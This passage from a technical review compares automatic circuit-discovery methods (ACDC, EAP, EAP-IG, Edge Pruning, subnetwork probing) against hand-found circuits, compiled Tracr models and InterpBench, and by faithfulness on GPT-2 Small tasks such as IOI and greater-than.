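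Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first and then applying ACDC to the remaining edges, and Bhaskar and colleagues mention a fast method such as EAP as a possible first stage for Edge Pruning. On the docstring task, EAP followed by ACDC recovered the hand-found circuit better than EAP alone. But the second stage cannot recover edges that the first stage discards. In the toy model, EAP would discard both a and b before ACDC or Edge Pruning could test them, whereas EAP-IG would keep both.

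## Agreement with circuits found by hand

The first comparisons, in 2023, treated a hand-found circuit as the right answer and measured how much of it each method recovered. Conmy and colleagues used ROC curves to compare ACDC with subnetwork probing and HISP. Later that year, the first comparison of EAP with ACDC used the same design.

### ACDC against the older pruning methods

Conmy and colleagues ran each method on IOI, greater-than and docstring, using either the KL divergence or the task's own score (the logit difference for IOI and docstring, the probability difference for greater-than). Removed edges carried values from the corrupted prompts. They counted recovered edges and recovered components separately. The component count is fairer to the two older methods, which choose whole components. The AUCs below come from the latest version of the paper because an earlier version had a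 bug in its HISP baseline.

| Score used | Task | ACDC, edges | Subnetwork probing, edges | HISP, edges | ACDC, components | Subnetwork probing, components | HISP, components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | IOI | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 | 0.880 | 0.842 | 0.668 |
| KL divergence | Greater-than | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 | 0.890 | 0.827 | 0.642 |
| KL divergence | Docstring | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 | 0.950 | 0.928 | 0.881 |
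| Task score | IOI | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 | 0.777 | 0.797 | 0.728 |
| Task score | Greater-than | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 | 0.766 | 0.811 | 0.631 |
| Task score | Docstring | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 | 0.938 | 0.941 | 0.889 |

With KL divergence as the metric, ACDC ranks first on all three tasks for both edges and components. With the task score, each method ranks first on one task for edges, and subnetwork probing narrowly ranks first on all three for components. Switching from KL divergence to the task score lowers ACDC's edge AUC on greater-than from 0.853 to 0.461, which is below chance.

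The drop fits the earlier point that a search can raise a task score too far. When ACDC maximises the logit difference, it removes any edge that works against the right answer. Some of the IOI circuits in these experiments reached logit differences above 15, compared with 4.11 for the full model. Such circuits lack the parts of the model that work against the right answer, some of which are in the hand-found circuit.

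The ACDC paper's best-known result comes from the setting with the lowest AUC in the table. On the greater-than task, with probability difference as the metric and a threshold of 0.01585, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 Small's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 belong to the circuit found by hand, and they cover all five of its component types. Random selections of 68 edges would include an average of about 0.5 edges from that circuit.

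The two results are compatible. The hand-found circuit has 262 edges, so these 68 edges, all of which it contains, give a true-positive rate of 26% at a false-positive rate of 0. If ACDC had produced only this circuit, the most pessimistic ROC curve would stay at a true-positive rate of 26% until it reached the full graph, for an AUC of 0.26. Drawing a straight line to the full graph instead would give 0.63. A search can therefore have a low AUC because it produced no good large circuits, even if its small ones are excellent, and people who want to read a circuit mostly care about small ones.

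ACDC's IOI circuits show the same trade-off. With the KL divergence as the metric, a threshold of 0.0575 and a simpler graph that did not split heads into queries, keys and values, ACDC kept nine attention heads. All nine are among the 26 that Wang and colleagues found by hand, and together they can do the task, but they include no negative name movers. At a threshold of 0.00398 on the full graph, ACDC kept 443 edges and found negative name movers, along with heads such as 9.2 and 11.11 that are not in the hand-found circuit. With the logit difference as the metric, it found no negative name movers at any threshold.

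The type of ablation matters as much as the score. When Conmy and colleagues replaced removed edges with zeros and kept the KL divergence, ACDC's edge AUC fell to 0.539 on IOI, 0.701 on greater-than and 0.906 on docstring. Subnetwork probing did much worse, with 0.486, 0.163 and 0.428. (On the Tracr programs, by contrast, ACDC did best with zeros.)

HISP's figures warrant some caution. Its edge AUCs with zero ablation match those with corrupted values to three decimals in five of the six cases, even though the two versions use different formulas. HISP also takes its gradient at the clean run, where the gradient of the KL divergence should be zero, so it is unclear what its KL scores measure.

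Conmy and colleagues describe the comparison between ACDC and subnetwork probing as mixed, and say ACDC's results are sensitive to the choice of score and settings. David Bau is more critical in *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, a set of Bau Lab course notes. He calls the results "relatively poor, especially compared to subgraph probing", and credits ACDC mainly with the idea that circuit discovery can be automated and then checked against known circuits. The table supports his comparison only if both scores count equally. Averaged over all six rows, the edge AUC is 0.84 for subnetwork probing and 0.79 for ACDC. With the KL divergence alone, which Conmy and colleagues recommend for ACDC, the average is 0.90 for ACDC and 0.86 for subnetwork probing.

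### EAP against ACDC

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with two versions of ACDC, one using the KL divergence and one using the task score, on the same three tasks. EAP had the highest AUC on two of them, and ACDC with the KL divergence had a higher AUC than EAP on the third.

The title "Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery" is a stronger claim than this result supports. The abstract makes the narrower claim that EAP has the higher average AUC across the tasks. The paper's argument also rests on EAP being competitive at recovering circuits while needing far less computation. EAP's wins on two of the three tasks support "competitive", but a single reversal would change the winner.

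The comparison is also complicated by the choice of score. EAP can't use the KL divergence, so using the same score for both methods means running ACDC with the task score, which had already given it AUCs of 0.461 and 0.589 on two of these tasks. It is fairer to compare each method in its best setting, and EAP won that comparison two to one. The plotting method may also lower ACDC's AUC, because ACDC is run at separate thresholds and the pessimistic curve through the resulting points reduces the area wherever they are far apart. EAP ranks every edge, so its curve has no such gaps.

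On docstring, Syed and colleagues added a third method, which measures every edge's effect by exact activation patching and keeps the edges with the largest effects. This is EAP without the gradient approximation, so it helps separate possible errors due to the approximation from those due to scoring each edge on its own. They considered exact patching too computationally demanding for GPT-2 Small, so the two cannot be separated for IOI and greater-than. On docstring, EAP's success is not explained by accurate estimates, since its scores correlate only weakly with the exact effects.

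EAP's most extreme scores on IOI separate the hand-found edges from the rest, with only six edges outside the hand-found circuit scoring above 0.25 in absolute value. Syed and colleagues also grouped the scores by the role of the head each edge leaves. Edges from name movers mostly had negative scores, because ablating them lowers the logit difference, and edges from negative name movers mostly had positive scores. EAP can keep both groups because it ranks edges by absolute value, whereas ACDC with the same task score lost the negative heads entirely. Scores for edges from earlier heads, including the S-inhibition and induction heads, centred on zero, so EAP's signal is clearest near the output, where heads affect the answer most directly.

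### EAP-IG and Edge Pruning

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* compares EAP-IG with EAP using precision and recall. Recall is the true-positive rate, and precision is the share of kept edges that belong to the reference circuit. When the reference circuit is small, false positives show up more clearly in precision than in the false-positive rate. A method that recovers 80% of the 262 edges in the greater-than circuit with a false-positive rate of 1% keeps about 210 correct edges and 327 wrong ones, so its precision is 39%.

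The paper followed Syed and colleagues in taking the top-scoring edges at every size from 1 to 200, without the greedy search or the clean-up. On greater-than, EAP-IG had better precision and recall than EAP for both edges and components. On IOI, the two methods were about equal on edges. EAP-IG started out ahead on components but fell slightly behind once recall was high.

Bhaskar and colleagues used ROC curves to compare Edge Pruning with ACDC. The curves count only components, because the manual studies had identified important components but not the edges between them. Edge Pruning's AUC was slightly higher than ACDC's on IOI and slightly lower on greater-than. The comparison did not include EAP.

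A component counts as recovered if the circuit contains at least one of its edges, which is a lenient rule. In the graph of 32,491 edges counted earlier, a head in layer 6 has 237 incoming edges and 187 outgoing ones. A random circuit of 100 edges would include at least one of these about 73% of the time, and a random circuit of 1,000 edges almost certainly would. Random choice still gives an AUC of 0.5, because heads outside the reference are just as likely to be included. But the component count is informative about a circuit of 1,000 edges only if those edges are concentrated on relatively few components.

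None of these studies plots all four methods together, and they use different versions of the hand-found circuits as the reference. For IOI, Conmy and colleagues added the MLPs to the hand-found circuit, while *Have Faith in Faithfulness* and Bhaskar and colleagues left MLPs out of the count. The studies support a loose ordering in which EAP-IG does at least about as well as EAP, EAP is close to ACDC in its best setting, and ACDC is close to Edge Pruning. The differences are too small and the tasks too few to show which method agrees best with the hand-found circuits.

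### How good is the answer key?

A hand-found circuit is useful as a reference because it comes from other people's experiments. If a method's IOI circuit contained none of the name movers, that would be a good reason to distrust the method. Very precise results, such as the 68 greater-than edges and the nine IOI heads, are the most convincing because they would almost never occur by chance.

Recall is harder to interpret. Conmy and colleagues' IOI reference connects whole groups of heads with one another, and no one had shown that each of its 1,041 edges matters. A method therefore loses recall if it correctly leaves out a useless connection between an S-inhibition head and a name mover. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that the references probably contain unnecessary edges and lack some important ones.

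A false positive may also be a real part of the circuit that the manual analysis missed. On docstring, ACDC found head 1.0, which was not in the original eight-head manual circuit. The analysts themselves later added this head because it improved the circuit's performance, and ACDC showed for the first time how it connects to the others. With the original circuit as the reference, head 1.0 would have been a false positive. Some of the extra heads in ACDC's larger IOI circuit may also be real parts of the circuit, but a ROC curve can't show whether they are.

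Docstring has the highest AUCs in the table, and also the clearest case against relying on them. Conmy and colleagues compared several circuits for the task:

| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Hand-found, by edges | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| Hand-found, eight heads with all their connections | 464 | 0.83 | −0.62 |
| ACDC, KL divergence, threshold 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
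| ACDC, KL divergence, threshold 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC, logit difference, threshold 0.067 | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |

The 34-edge circuit closely matches the hand-found edges and fails at the task in the same way. At least 61 edges in the 98-edge circuit must be outside the reference and count as false positives, but the circuit performs almost as well as the full model. Choosing between ACDC's circuits by precision would therefore favor the 34-edge circuit, even though it fails at the task. The 98-edge circuit also beats the manual eight-head circuit on both measures with about a fifth of the edges.

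Even a method that recovered the edges perfectly would miss part of what the analysts understood. To save time, Conmy and colleagues built their docstring graph without separate edges for different positions, so no circuit in that graph can represent the two functions of head 1.4.

Bhaskar and colleagues further object that the manual studies also tested one ablation at a time and did not consider how ablations interact. With the OR gate from the previous section, an analyst who patches one input at a time may leave out both inputs, as EAP does. The analyst and EAP would then agree only because they made the same mistake, and Edge Pruning would score lower for keeping one input. The objection doesn't apply equally to every reference. Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers by knocking out several heads at once.

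Syed and colleagues also point out that recovery of a known circuit can only be measured on tasks people have already analysed, whereas automatic methods are meant for those they haven't.

### Overlap and faithfulness

These objections concern the quality of the references. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) raises a more basic objection that would apply even to a perfect reference. A circuit can share most of its parts with the right circuit and still not reproduce the model's behaviour. If a task depends on a chain of ten edges and a circuit contains nine of them, the overlap is 90%, but no information gets through the chain.

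The most extreme case is the EAP circuit for IOI mentioned earlier, which contained at least 90% of the hand-found components but was 0% faithful. The equivalent circuit for greater-than was 51% faithful. The result was similar for subject–verb agreement, where the reference was a circuit built from exact patching scores. At sizes of about 250 edges and above, EAP's circuit shared more components and edges with this reference than EAP-IG's did, but was much less faithful, probably because it lacked the edge from the embedding to the first MLP.

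A second experiment tested whether overlap between circuits can show that a model uses the same mechanism for two tasks. It covered nine tasks, including three versions of greater-than. For each pair, the paper measured the intersection over union of the two circuits (the number of components or edges they share divided by the number that appear in either) and how faithful each circuit was on the other's task. Overlap correlated with this cross-task faithfulness at 0.86 for components and 0.83 for edges.

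Much of that correlation comes from easy cases, in which the circuits share either very little or nearly everything. Moderate overlap was a poor predictor of whether one task's circuit would be faithful on another task. The circuit for naming a country from its capital and the circuit for hypernymy (naming a word's category, such as "gems" for "diamonds") had a component overlap of 0.58. The hypernymy circuit was 61% faithful on the capital task, but the capital circuit was only 20% faithful on hypernymy. No symmetric measure of overlap can predict both numbers. The paper also reports recall, which can differ between the two directions, but recall overestimated the similarity of other pairs, such as greater-than and hypernymy.

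The underlying problem is that overlap weights every edge equally. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* suggests a distance between circuits that weights edges by their importance, and recommends that researchers publish edge scores with their circuits so that others can calculate it. In the meantime, it advises measuring faithfulness directly, which requires no reference circuit. Bhaskar and colleagues followed this advice, judging Edge Pruning mainly by faithfulness and putting the ROC curves in an appendix.

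A faithful circuit can still be incomplete, so measuring faithfulness doesn't fully replace comparison with a reference circuit. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* therefore suggests that overlap may be better treated as a measure of completeness, provided that the hand-found circuit is itself complete. That is doubtful for the IOI circuit, which has undocumented heads and assumed connections.

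## Tests on models whose circuit is known in advance

When a method disagrees with a hand-found circuit, either may be wrong. Researchers can remove this doubt by choosing the algorithm first and then making a transformer that runs it. They have done this by compiling a program directly into weights and by training a network under constraints that fix what each component does.

### Compiled programs

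Tracr builds a transformer from a program written in RASP, a small language whose operations match what the parts of a transformer can do. Some operations move information between positions, as attention heads do, and others change the value at each position separately, as MLPs do. Tracr assigns each operation to a head or an MLP and sets the weights to perform it. The model isn't trained, so anyone can determine its circuit from the program.

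In xproportion, the first MLP marks every "x", turning a, x, b, x into 0, 1, 0, 1. An attention head in the second layer then averages the marks from the start of the list to each position, giving 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5. The model also has an attention head in the first layer and an MLP in the second, but the program uses neither. A discovery method should keep the edges the program uses and drop the rest.

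Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC, subnetwork probing and HISP on both programs. The edge AUCs depend heavily on what replaces a removed edge:

| Replacement value | Program | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | xproportion | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 |
| Corrupted | reverse | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 |
| Zero | xproportion | 1.000 | 0.829 | 0.679 |
| Zero | reverse | 1.000 | 0.801 | 0.577 |

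With zero ablation, ACDC found exactly the right edges at any threshold above 0. It also found the right circuit in a finer graph that separates individual neurons. With corrupted activations, its AUC on the reverse task was far below chance. The main text says ACDC did best on reverse in this setting, but the paper's table shows HISP well ahead. HISP's AUCs are the same in both settings, as they mostly were on the language tasks, so the same caution applies to them.

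ACDC's perfect score is probably due partly to the way Tracr builds models. Most of a compiled model's weights and activations are zero, as Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *INTERPBENCH*. If an unused component already outputs zeros, replacing its output with zeros changes nothing, so any positive threshold removes its edges. In a trained model like GPT-2 Small, unused components don't output exact zeros.

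### Two correct circuits for one program

Miller and colleagues attribute ACDC's poor results with corrupted values to the reference circuit. For xproportion, the problem is the edge from the input to the second-layer head. This edge carries the tokens and their positions, but the head uses only the positions, which determine the marks it should average.

Suppose the clean input a, x, b, x is paired with the corrupted input x, a, a, b. At the third position, the edge carries "b, position 3" on the clean input and "a, position 3" on the corrupted one. Resample ablation replaces the first with the second, which changes only the letter. The head does not use the letter, so the output stays the same. Zero ablation also removes the position, which the head needs to select the marks it averages. The edge therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation.

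The reference circuit of Conmy and colleagues includes this edge, so it is the right reference for zero ablation. If a method that patches in corrupted values correctly finds that removing the edge does no harm and omits it, the method's measured recall falls. Miller and colleagues built a second reference containing only the edges that resample ablation requires. ACDC, subnetwork probing and HISP all recovered both programs perfectly when measured against this second reference.

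Miller and colleagues had changed only the reference for ACDC, but they had also modified the other two methods to score edges instead of components. The component-based versions might never have ranked the edges correctly. Scoring edges by HISP's formula is close to running EAP, which suggests that the kind of estimate EAP uses can also recover a compiled circuit.

The mismatch between ablations can't be the whole reason the published AUCs are so low if those AUCs come from runs with randomised positions. Conmy and colleagues randomised the position signals in their corrupted runs because ACDC otherwise missed every component that depends only on position. The disputed edge might then carry "a, position 1" at the third position, and removing it should affect the output.

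Which reference is correct depends on whether working out positions counts as part of the task, and the program doesn't determine that.

Bhaskar and colleagues tested Edge Pruning on the same programs with zero ablation, and it recovered both circuits exactly. For xproportion, 720 training steps were enough. Reverse was harder because the penalty for missing the sparsity target easily became too weak or too strong. They solved this by training for 6,000 steps, raising the sparsity target gradually over the first 5,900, and using different learning rates and targets. This run still took less than five minutes on one GPU. ACDC needed no comparable tuning with zero ablation. The need for tuning matters more on a natural task, where researchers have no reference circuit to check the settings against.

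Once the ablations match, all the methods reach the maximum score on these programs, so the scores can't be used to rank them. The programs are more useful as a minimum requirement, because a method that fails on a circuit of 10 or 15 edges under the right ablation has a basic fault.

### Training a network to run a known circuit

Gupta and colleagues built the benchmark InterpBench to provide harder and more natural models. It contains 86 small transformers. One performs a simplified version of IOI, and the other 85 implement Tracr programs for tasks such as removing repeated tokens, detecting spam keywords and reversing each word in a list. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and the other 59 come from TracrBench, an existing collection.

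Each network starts as an ordinary untrained transformer, usually with more attention heads than the compiled model. Gupta and colleagues assign each component of the compiled circuit to a component of the new network, then train the network with three losses.

The first loss makes matching components play the same role. It compares the two models after the same activation patch on one component. For xproportion, suppose the model runs on a, x, b, x and the patch comes from x, a, a, b. In the compiled model, the patch changes the marks from 0, 1, 0, 1 to 1, 0, 0, 0, and the output becomes 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25. The new network must give this output when the same patch is applied to its corresponding MLP.

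Training with this loss alone, known as interchange intervention training, allows components outside the circuit to affect the output. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2, and its output is the sum of three components. Component A is in the circuit and computes 3x + 2. B and C are outside it and compute x and −x. For x = 1, the output is 5 + 1 − 1 = 5. If A is given its value for x = 4, the output is 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, which is correct for x = 4. The network passes this test, but giving only B its value for x = 4 changes the output from 5 to 8.

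The second loss closes this gap by intervening on components outside the circuit and penalising any change in the output. Gupta and colleagues call the result strict interchange intervention training. The third loss penalises wrong answers when there is no intervention. They trained each of the 16 Tracr-based models in their comparison until it passed both kinds of intervention test on every validation example.

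### ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG on InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues ran five methods on these 16 models: ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG with ten steps, and two versions of subnetwork probing. The node version learns a mask over components. The edge version learns a mask over edges, so it is the most similar of the five to Edge Pruning. Training had fixed the role of whole attention heads but not of their query, key and value inputs, so they merged those inputs before calculating each edge AUC.

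They summarise the differences with an effect size called Â₁₂. It is the probability that an AUC drawn at random from one method's results is higher than one drawn from the other's, with ties counting as half. If one method's AUCs are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and another's are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the first wins seven of the nine possible pairings and ties one, so the effect size is 7.5/9, or 0.83. A value of 0.5 means neither method tends to score higher. Gupta and colleagues count values above 0.71 as large. Each number below is the probability that the method in the row beats the method in the column:

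| | Node probing | Edge probing | EAP | EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.742 | 0.541 | 0.91 | 0.555 |
| Node probing | – | 0.355 | 0.844 | 0.316 |
| Edge probing | – | – | 0.887 | 0.486 |
| EAP | – | – | – | 0.111 |

EAP does clearly worse than every other method. ACDC beats EAP in 91% of pairings, and EAP beats EAP-IG in only 11%. ACDC, EAP-IG and edge probing perform similarly, and node probing falls between them and EAP. The effect size measures how often one method beats another but not by how much, so 0.91 could come from large differences in AUC or from small, consistent ones.

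The significance tests give some information about how consistently one method beats another across models. Gupta and colleagues say they used the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test, which ignores which model each AUC came from, but several of their p-values match a paired signed-rank test, which compares two methods model by model. The p-value for edge probing against EAP is 0.000031, or 2/2¹⁶. This is the lowest value a paired test can give with 16 models, and it requires one method to win on all 16. A paired test would also explain why ACDC's lead over edge probing is significant (p = 0.028) while its lead over EAP-IG is not (p = 0.099), even though the second effect size is slightly larger.

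Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but their evidence doesn't establish this, because 16 models may be too few to reveal a modest difference. The evidence against plain EAP is much stronger.

### Why EAP did so badly

Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their models and suggest that training to 100% accuracy on the intervention tests may be responsible. The score they used for EAP on classification tasks could shrink the gradients further. It was the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability of the right answer. Its slope with respect to the right answer's logit is p − 1, which is −0.4 when p is 0.6 but only −0.0001 when p is 0.9999. EAP takes its gradient on the clean input, where a fully trained model is most certain, whereas EAP-IG also takes gradients on blends of the clean and corrupted inputs, where the model is probably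 less certain.

Gradients shrink by different factors on different prompts because the model is more certain on some than on others. When EAP averages its scores across prompts, the few on which the model is least sure can dominate the result. Shrinking every gradient by the same factor would not change the ranking.

Gupta and colleagues explain the weaker results of subnetwork probing the same way. This explanation fits the node version less well, because the edge version also relies on gradients and came close to ACDC. The node version has a more obvious handicap, since it can't choose individual edges.

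A later test gives EAP a better result. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues (2025) introduced in *MIB*, includes a model trained to implement a known IOI circuit. On this model the benchmark measures recovery of the circuit, while on ordinary language models it measures faithfulness. The AUROC values are as follows:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 |
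| Exact patching of single edges | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 |
| UGS | 0.74 |

UGS (uniform gradient sampling) learns a mask over edges. EAP scores within 0.02 of both UGS and the input version of EAP-IG. A random ranking should score 0.5 on average but scored 0.44 here, which gives a rough idea of how much a single result can vary by chance. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 therefore mean little, and even the 0.08 difference between EAP and the activation version of EAP-IG is only suggestive.

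The two tests differ in several ways. The 2025 figures come from one model and one task, whereas Gupta and colleagues used 16. The score may also matter, because the logit difference, the usual choice for IOI, does not necessarily flatten out as the model becomes more certain. EAP with this score could therefore avoid the problem it had with cross-entropy. The tests may also have used different versions of EAP-IG. Gupta and colleagues cite *Sparse Feature Circuits*, whose version blends the outputs of components instead of the input embeddings. If they ran that version, both tests found that blending activations beats plain EAP, and their results differ only in the size of the gap.

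The score of 0.28 for exact patching is harder to explain. EAP approximates exact patching, yet it scored 0.45 higher. If components outside the circuit have no effect, exact patching should also rank their edges at the bottom. The low score may be specific to this model or its reference circuit, and it would need to be replicated on other models before it was evidence against exact patching in general.

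### How natural are these models?

To test how realistic their semi-synthetic networks were, Gupta and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on the same tasks without interventions. For xproportion, the KL divergence between the weight distributions of one MLP matrix was 0.16 for the ordinary and semi-synthetic models, and 6.87 for the ordinary and compiled ones. They also ran ACDC at a range of thresholds, mean-ablated the components it rejected, and recorded each model's accuracy. Averaged over five tasks, the ordinary models' accuracy had a correlation of 0.80 with the semi-synthetic models' accuracy and 0.57 with the compiled models'. ACDC also usually found circuits more easily in the compiled models.

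The semi-synthetic models therefore resemble small trained networks much more than Tracr's output does. But each performs a single algorithm, and their circuits are far more sharply defined than anything in GPT-2 Small. Patching a single component from another prompt changes the semi-synthetic IOI model's answer on 48% to 100% of prompts if the component is in the circuit, and on no more than 0.1% if it isn't. In GPT-2 Small, the average is 2.8% for components in the hand-found IOI circuit and 0.9% for those outside it, and some heads outside the circuit matter more than some inside it. These averages leave out the first MLP, which Gupta and colleagues excluded because its status is unclear.

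The known circuits also depend on the type of ablation, as they did for Tracr. Resampling or mean-ablating a component outside the circuit rarely changes the output of the 16 models, but zero ablation sometimes does. In one model, which compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, zeroing a typical component outside the circuit changes the output on 75% of inputs.

A stricter check mean-ablates everything outside the circuit together. Accuracy on the classification tasks then ranges from 63% to 100%. Accuracy for the xproportion model drops to 0% if its outputs must be within 0.05 of the originals, but is 84% if they must be within 0.25. Training had intervened on one outside component at a time, so a model could still contain backup components that become active only when others fail. For the 69 models added after the comparison, Gupta and colleagues intervened instead on a random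 half of the outside components at once.

Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case test, meaning that a method that can't find its circuits won't give faithful results in large language models. That inference is doubtful for EAP, whose results on the hand-found circuits were competitive with ACDC's. If EAP fails on InterpBench because the networks were trained to near-certainty, it may do better in a model like GPT-2 Small, whose predictions are less certain. Success on InterpBench doesn't guarantee success elsewhere either, because a method that can separate effects of 48% from effects of 0.1% may still struggle to separate 2.8% from 0.9%.

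## Faithfulness at equal circuit size on GPT-2 Small

Researchers can test faithfulness without a reference circuit, so they can use ordinary trained models and tasks that nobody has analysed by hand. A larger circuit usually preserves more of the model's behaviour, so a fair comparison requires circuits with the same number of edges.

### Reading a faithfulness curve

Most studies repeat the test at many circuit sizes and plot faithfulness against the number of edges. The plot shows which method is more faithful at a given size and which needs fewer edges to reach a given faithfulness. These two comparisons can give very different impressions of how far apart the methods are, because where the curves are nearly flat, a difference of 0.02 in faithfulness may correspond to thousands of edges.

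All the curves start at 0 for the empty circuit and end at 1 for the full graph. Methods can only differ in between, and their order can change along the way. Take a toy model with three edges and the output

y = 0.4u + 0.6vw,

where u, v and w are all 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Edge u contributes 0.4 by itself, while v and w contribute 0.6 only if the circuit contains both. EAP scores the three edges at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6, so it takes v and w first. EAP-IG with five steps scores them at 0.4, 0.36 and 0.36, so it takes u first. The resulting circuits have these faithfulness scores:

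| Edges kept | EAP | EAP-IG | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

EAP-IG performs best with one edge and EAP with two. No single ranking can be best at both sizes, because the best two-edge circuit does not contain the best one-edge circuit. Larger circuits from ACDC and Edge Pruning need not contain the smaller ones, because ACDC runs a new search for each threshold and Edge Pruning trains new masks for each target sparsity.

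A curve can also fall as the circuit grows, for example when an IOI circuit gains a negative name mover.

Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, found curves that cross in a real model. Elimadi trained two copies of GPT-2 Small further on the same text. One copy received ordinary training and the other adversarial training, which adds small perturbations to the input embeddings that raise the model's loss. Both copies still answer more than 99% of IOI prompts correctly. Elimadi then ran EAP-IG on each and recorded the first tested circuit size that reached each level of faithfulness:

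| Copy of GPT-2 Small | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Adversarial training | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The ordinary copy has the smaller circuit at the 70% threshold, but at 95% it needs eight times as many edges as the other model, about half of the whole graph. The ordinary copy scores better on area under the curve, 0.87 to 0.60. This example compares two models using one method, but a comparison of two methods on one model could produce the same pattern, and which method ranked first would then depend on the threshold.

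### EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching on six tasks

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* plots such curves for EAP, EAP-IG and exact activation patching. As in the earlier docstring comparison, exact patching shows how EAP would perform without the gradient approximation. The tasks include IOI, greater-than, subject–verb agreement, hypernymy, gender bias and capital–country. In the gender bias task, the model should continue "The nurse said that" with "she", and in the capital–country task, it should continue "Tirana, the capital of" with "Albania".

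The paper tests circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges, and up to 2,000 where no circuit of 1,000 is faithful. It aims for circuits with 1–2% of the edges, or about 325 to 650, that are at least 85% faithful. The main results are as follows:

| Task | Model's score, clean prompts | Model's score, corrupted prompts | EAP and EAP-IG | Exact patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3.80 | 0.03 | Both level off at about 0.6 | Soon passes 0.8 |
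| Gender bias | 0.88 | −3.22 | Both pass 0.8 | Ahead of both up to 500 edges |
| Greater-than | 0.81 | −0.46 | EAP-IG ahead by about 0.1 at small sizes | No clear lead |
| Capital–country | 6.12 | −6.72 | EAP-IG ahead by at least 0.2 at every size | No clear lead |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.16 | −0.16 | EAP at 0 until 1,000 edges, EAP-IG far ahead | Avoids EAP's failure |
| Hypernymy | 0.21 | −0.07 | EAP about halfway at 2,000 edges, EAP-IG with KL fully faithful | Below EAP-IG with KL |

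EAP-IG is at least as faithful as EAP on every task. It improves on EAP very little on IOI and gender bias, but on subject–verb agreement it finds a working circuit where EAP finds a useless one. On three related tasks, EAP-IG with the KL divergence reached 85% faithfulness within the target size. It needed 300 edges for greater-than with prices, 200 for greater-than with number sequences, and 300 for naming a capital from its country.

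The circuits are not exactly equal in size, because the paper counts edges before removing disconnected parts. On subject–verb agreement, this removal reduced the 1,000 selected edges to 807 for EAP, 916 for EAP-IG and 970 for EAP-IG with the KL divergence. EAP had fewer working edges only because more of its selected edges were disconnected.

Exact patching's lead on IOI suggests that the gradient estimate loses some accuracy there, but the lead appears only with the logit difference, not with the KL divergence. On hypernymy, exact patching does worse than a method meant to approximate it. Measuring each edge's own effect accurately is therefore not enough to find the most faithful circuit, as the OR gate showed earlier. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* also warns that EAP-IG's hypernymy circuit may score high partly because it leaves out heads that work against the right answer.

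The same faithfulness score also means different things on different tasks, because the scores on corrupted prompts differ. An IOI circuit with a faithfulness of 0.6 has a logit difference of 0.03 + 0.6 × 3.77, or about 2.3, so it gives the right name a clearly higher logit. A gender-bias circuit with a faithfulness of 0.8 has a logit difference of −3.22 + 0.8 × 4.10, or about 0.06, so it gives "she" and "he" almost equal logits, although it should reproduce the bias.

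The same arithmetic explains some of the gap between two sets of IOI results. EAP-IG levels off at 0.6 in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* but reaches 0.85 at 1,000 edges on Elimadi's ordinary copy of the model. Elimadi corrupts prompts by swapping the two names, which reverses the correct answer. The earlier paper replaces the repeated name with a third one, which leaves the logit difference near zero. A circuit that preserves 60% of the original logit difference therefore scores 0.6 with the third-name prompts but about 0.8 with the swapped ones.

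The paper repeats the comparison on two larger models, GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, with 100 examples per task. It omits exact patching, which would have required too much compute. EAP-IG's circuits are more faithful wherever the curves visibly differ.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, argue that EAP-IG still wastes some of its steps. They followed the gradient at one IOI edge along the straight path between the two inputs and found it close to zero in the first and last fifths. With five steps, the points at 20%, 80% and 100% lie in or on the border of these flat stretches. They report that, at equal sparsity, their adaptive path improves faithfulness by up to 17.7% over earlier gradient methods across six tasks. Elimadi tried EAP-GP in a pilot but used EAP-IG for the main results.

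### Edge Pruning, ACDC and EAP on held-out prompts

Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning with ACDC and EAP on four tasks: single-template IOI, 30-template IOI, greater-than, and gendered pronouns. In the pronoun task, GPT-2 Small should continue "So Evan is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". The researchers used 50 to 200 prompts to find circuits with each method, then scored the circuits on held-out prompts, including 378 for pronouns and 12,240 for greater-than. Separate test data matters because a method choosing among 32,000 edges using only 50 prompts can easily keep edges that help only on those prompts.

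The main measure of faithfulness was the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's. On single-template IOI and pronouns, the three methods were close at low sparsity, and Edge Pruning was slightly better at high sparsity. On 30-template IOI and greater-than, Edge Pruning was considerably more faithful than the other two, especially at high sparsity.

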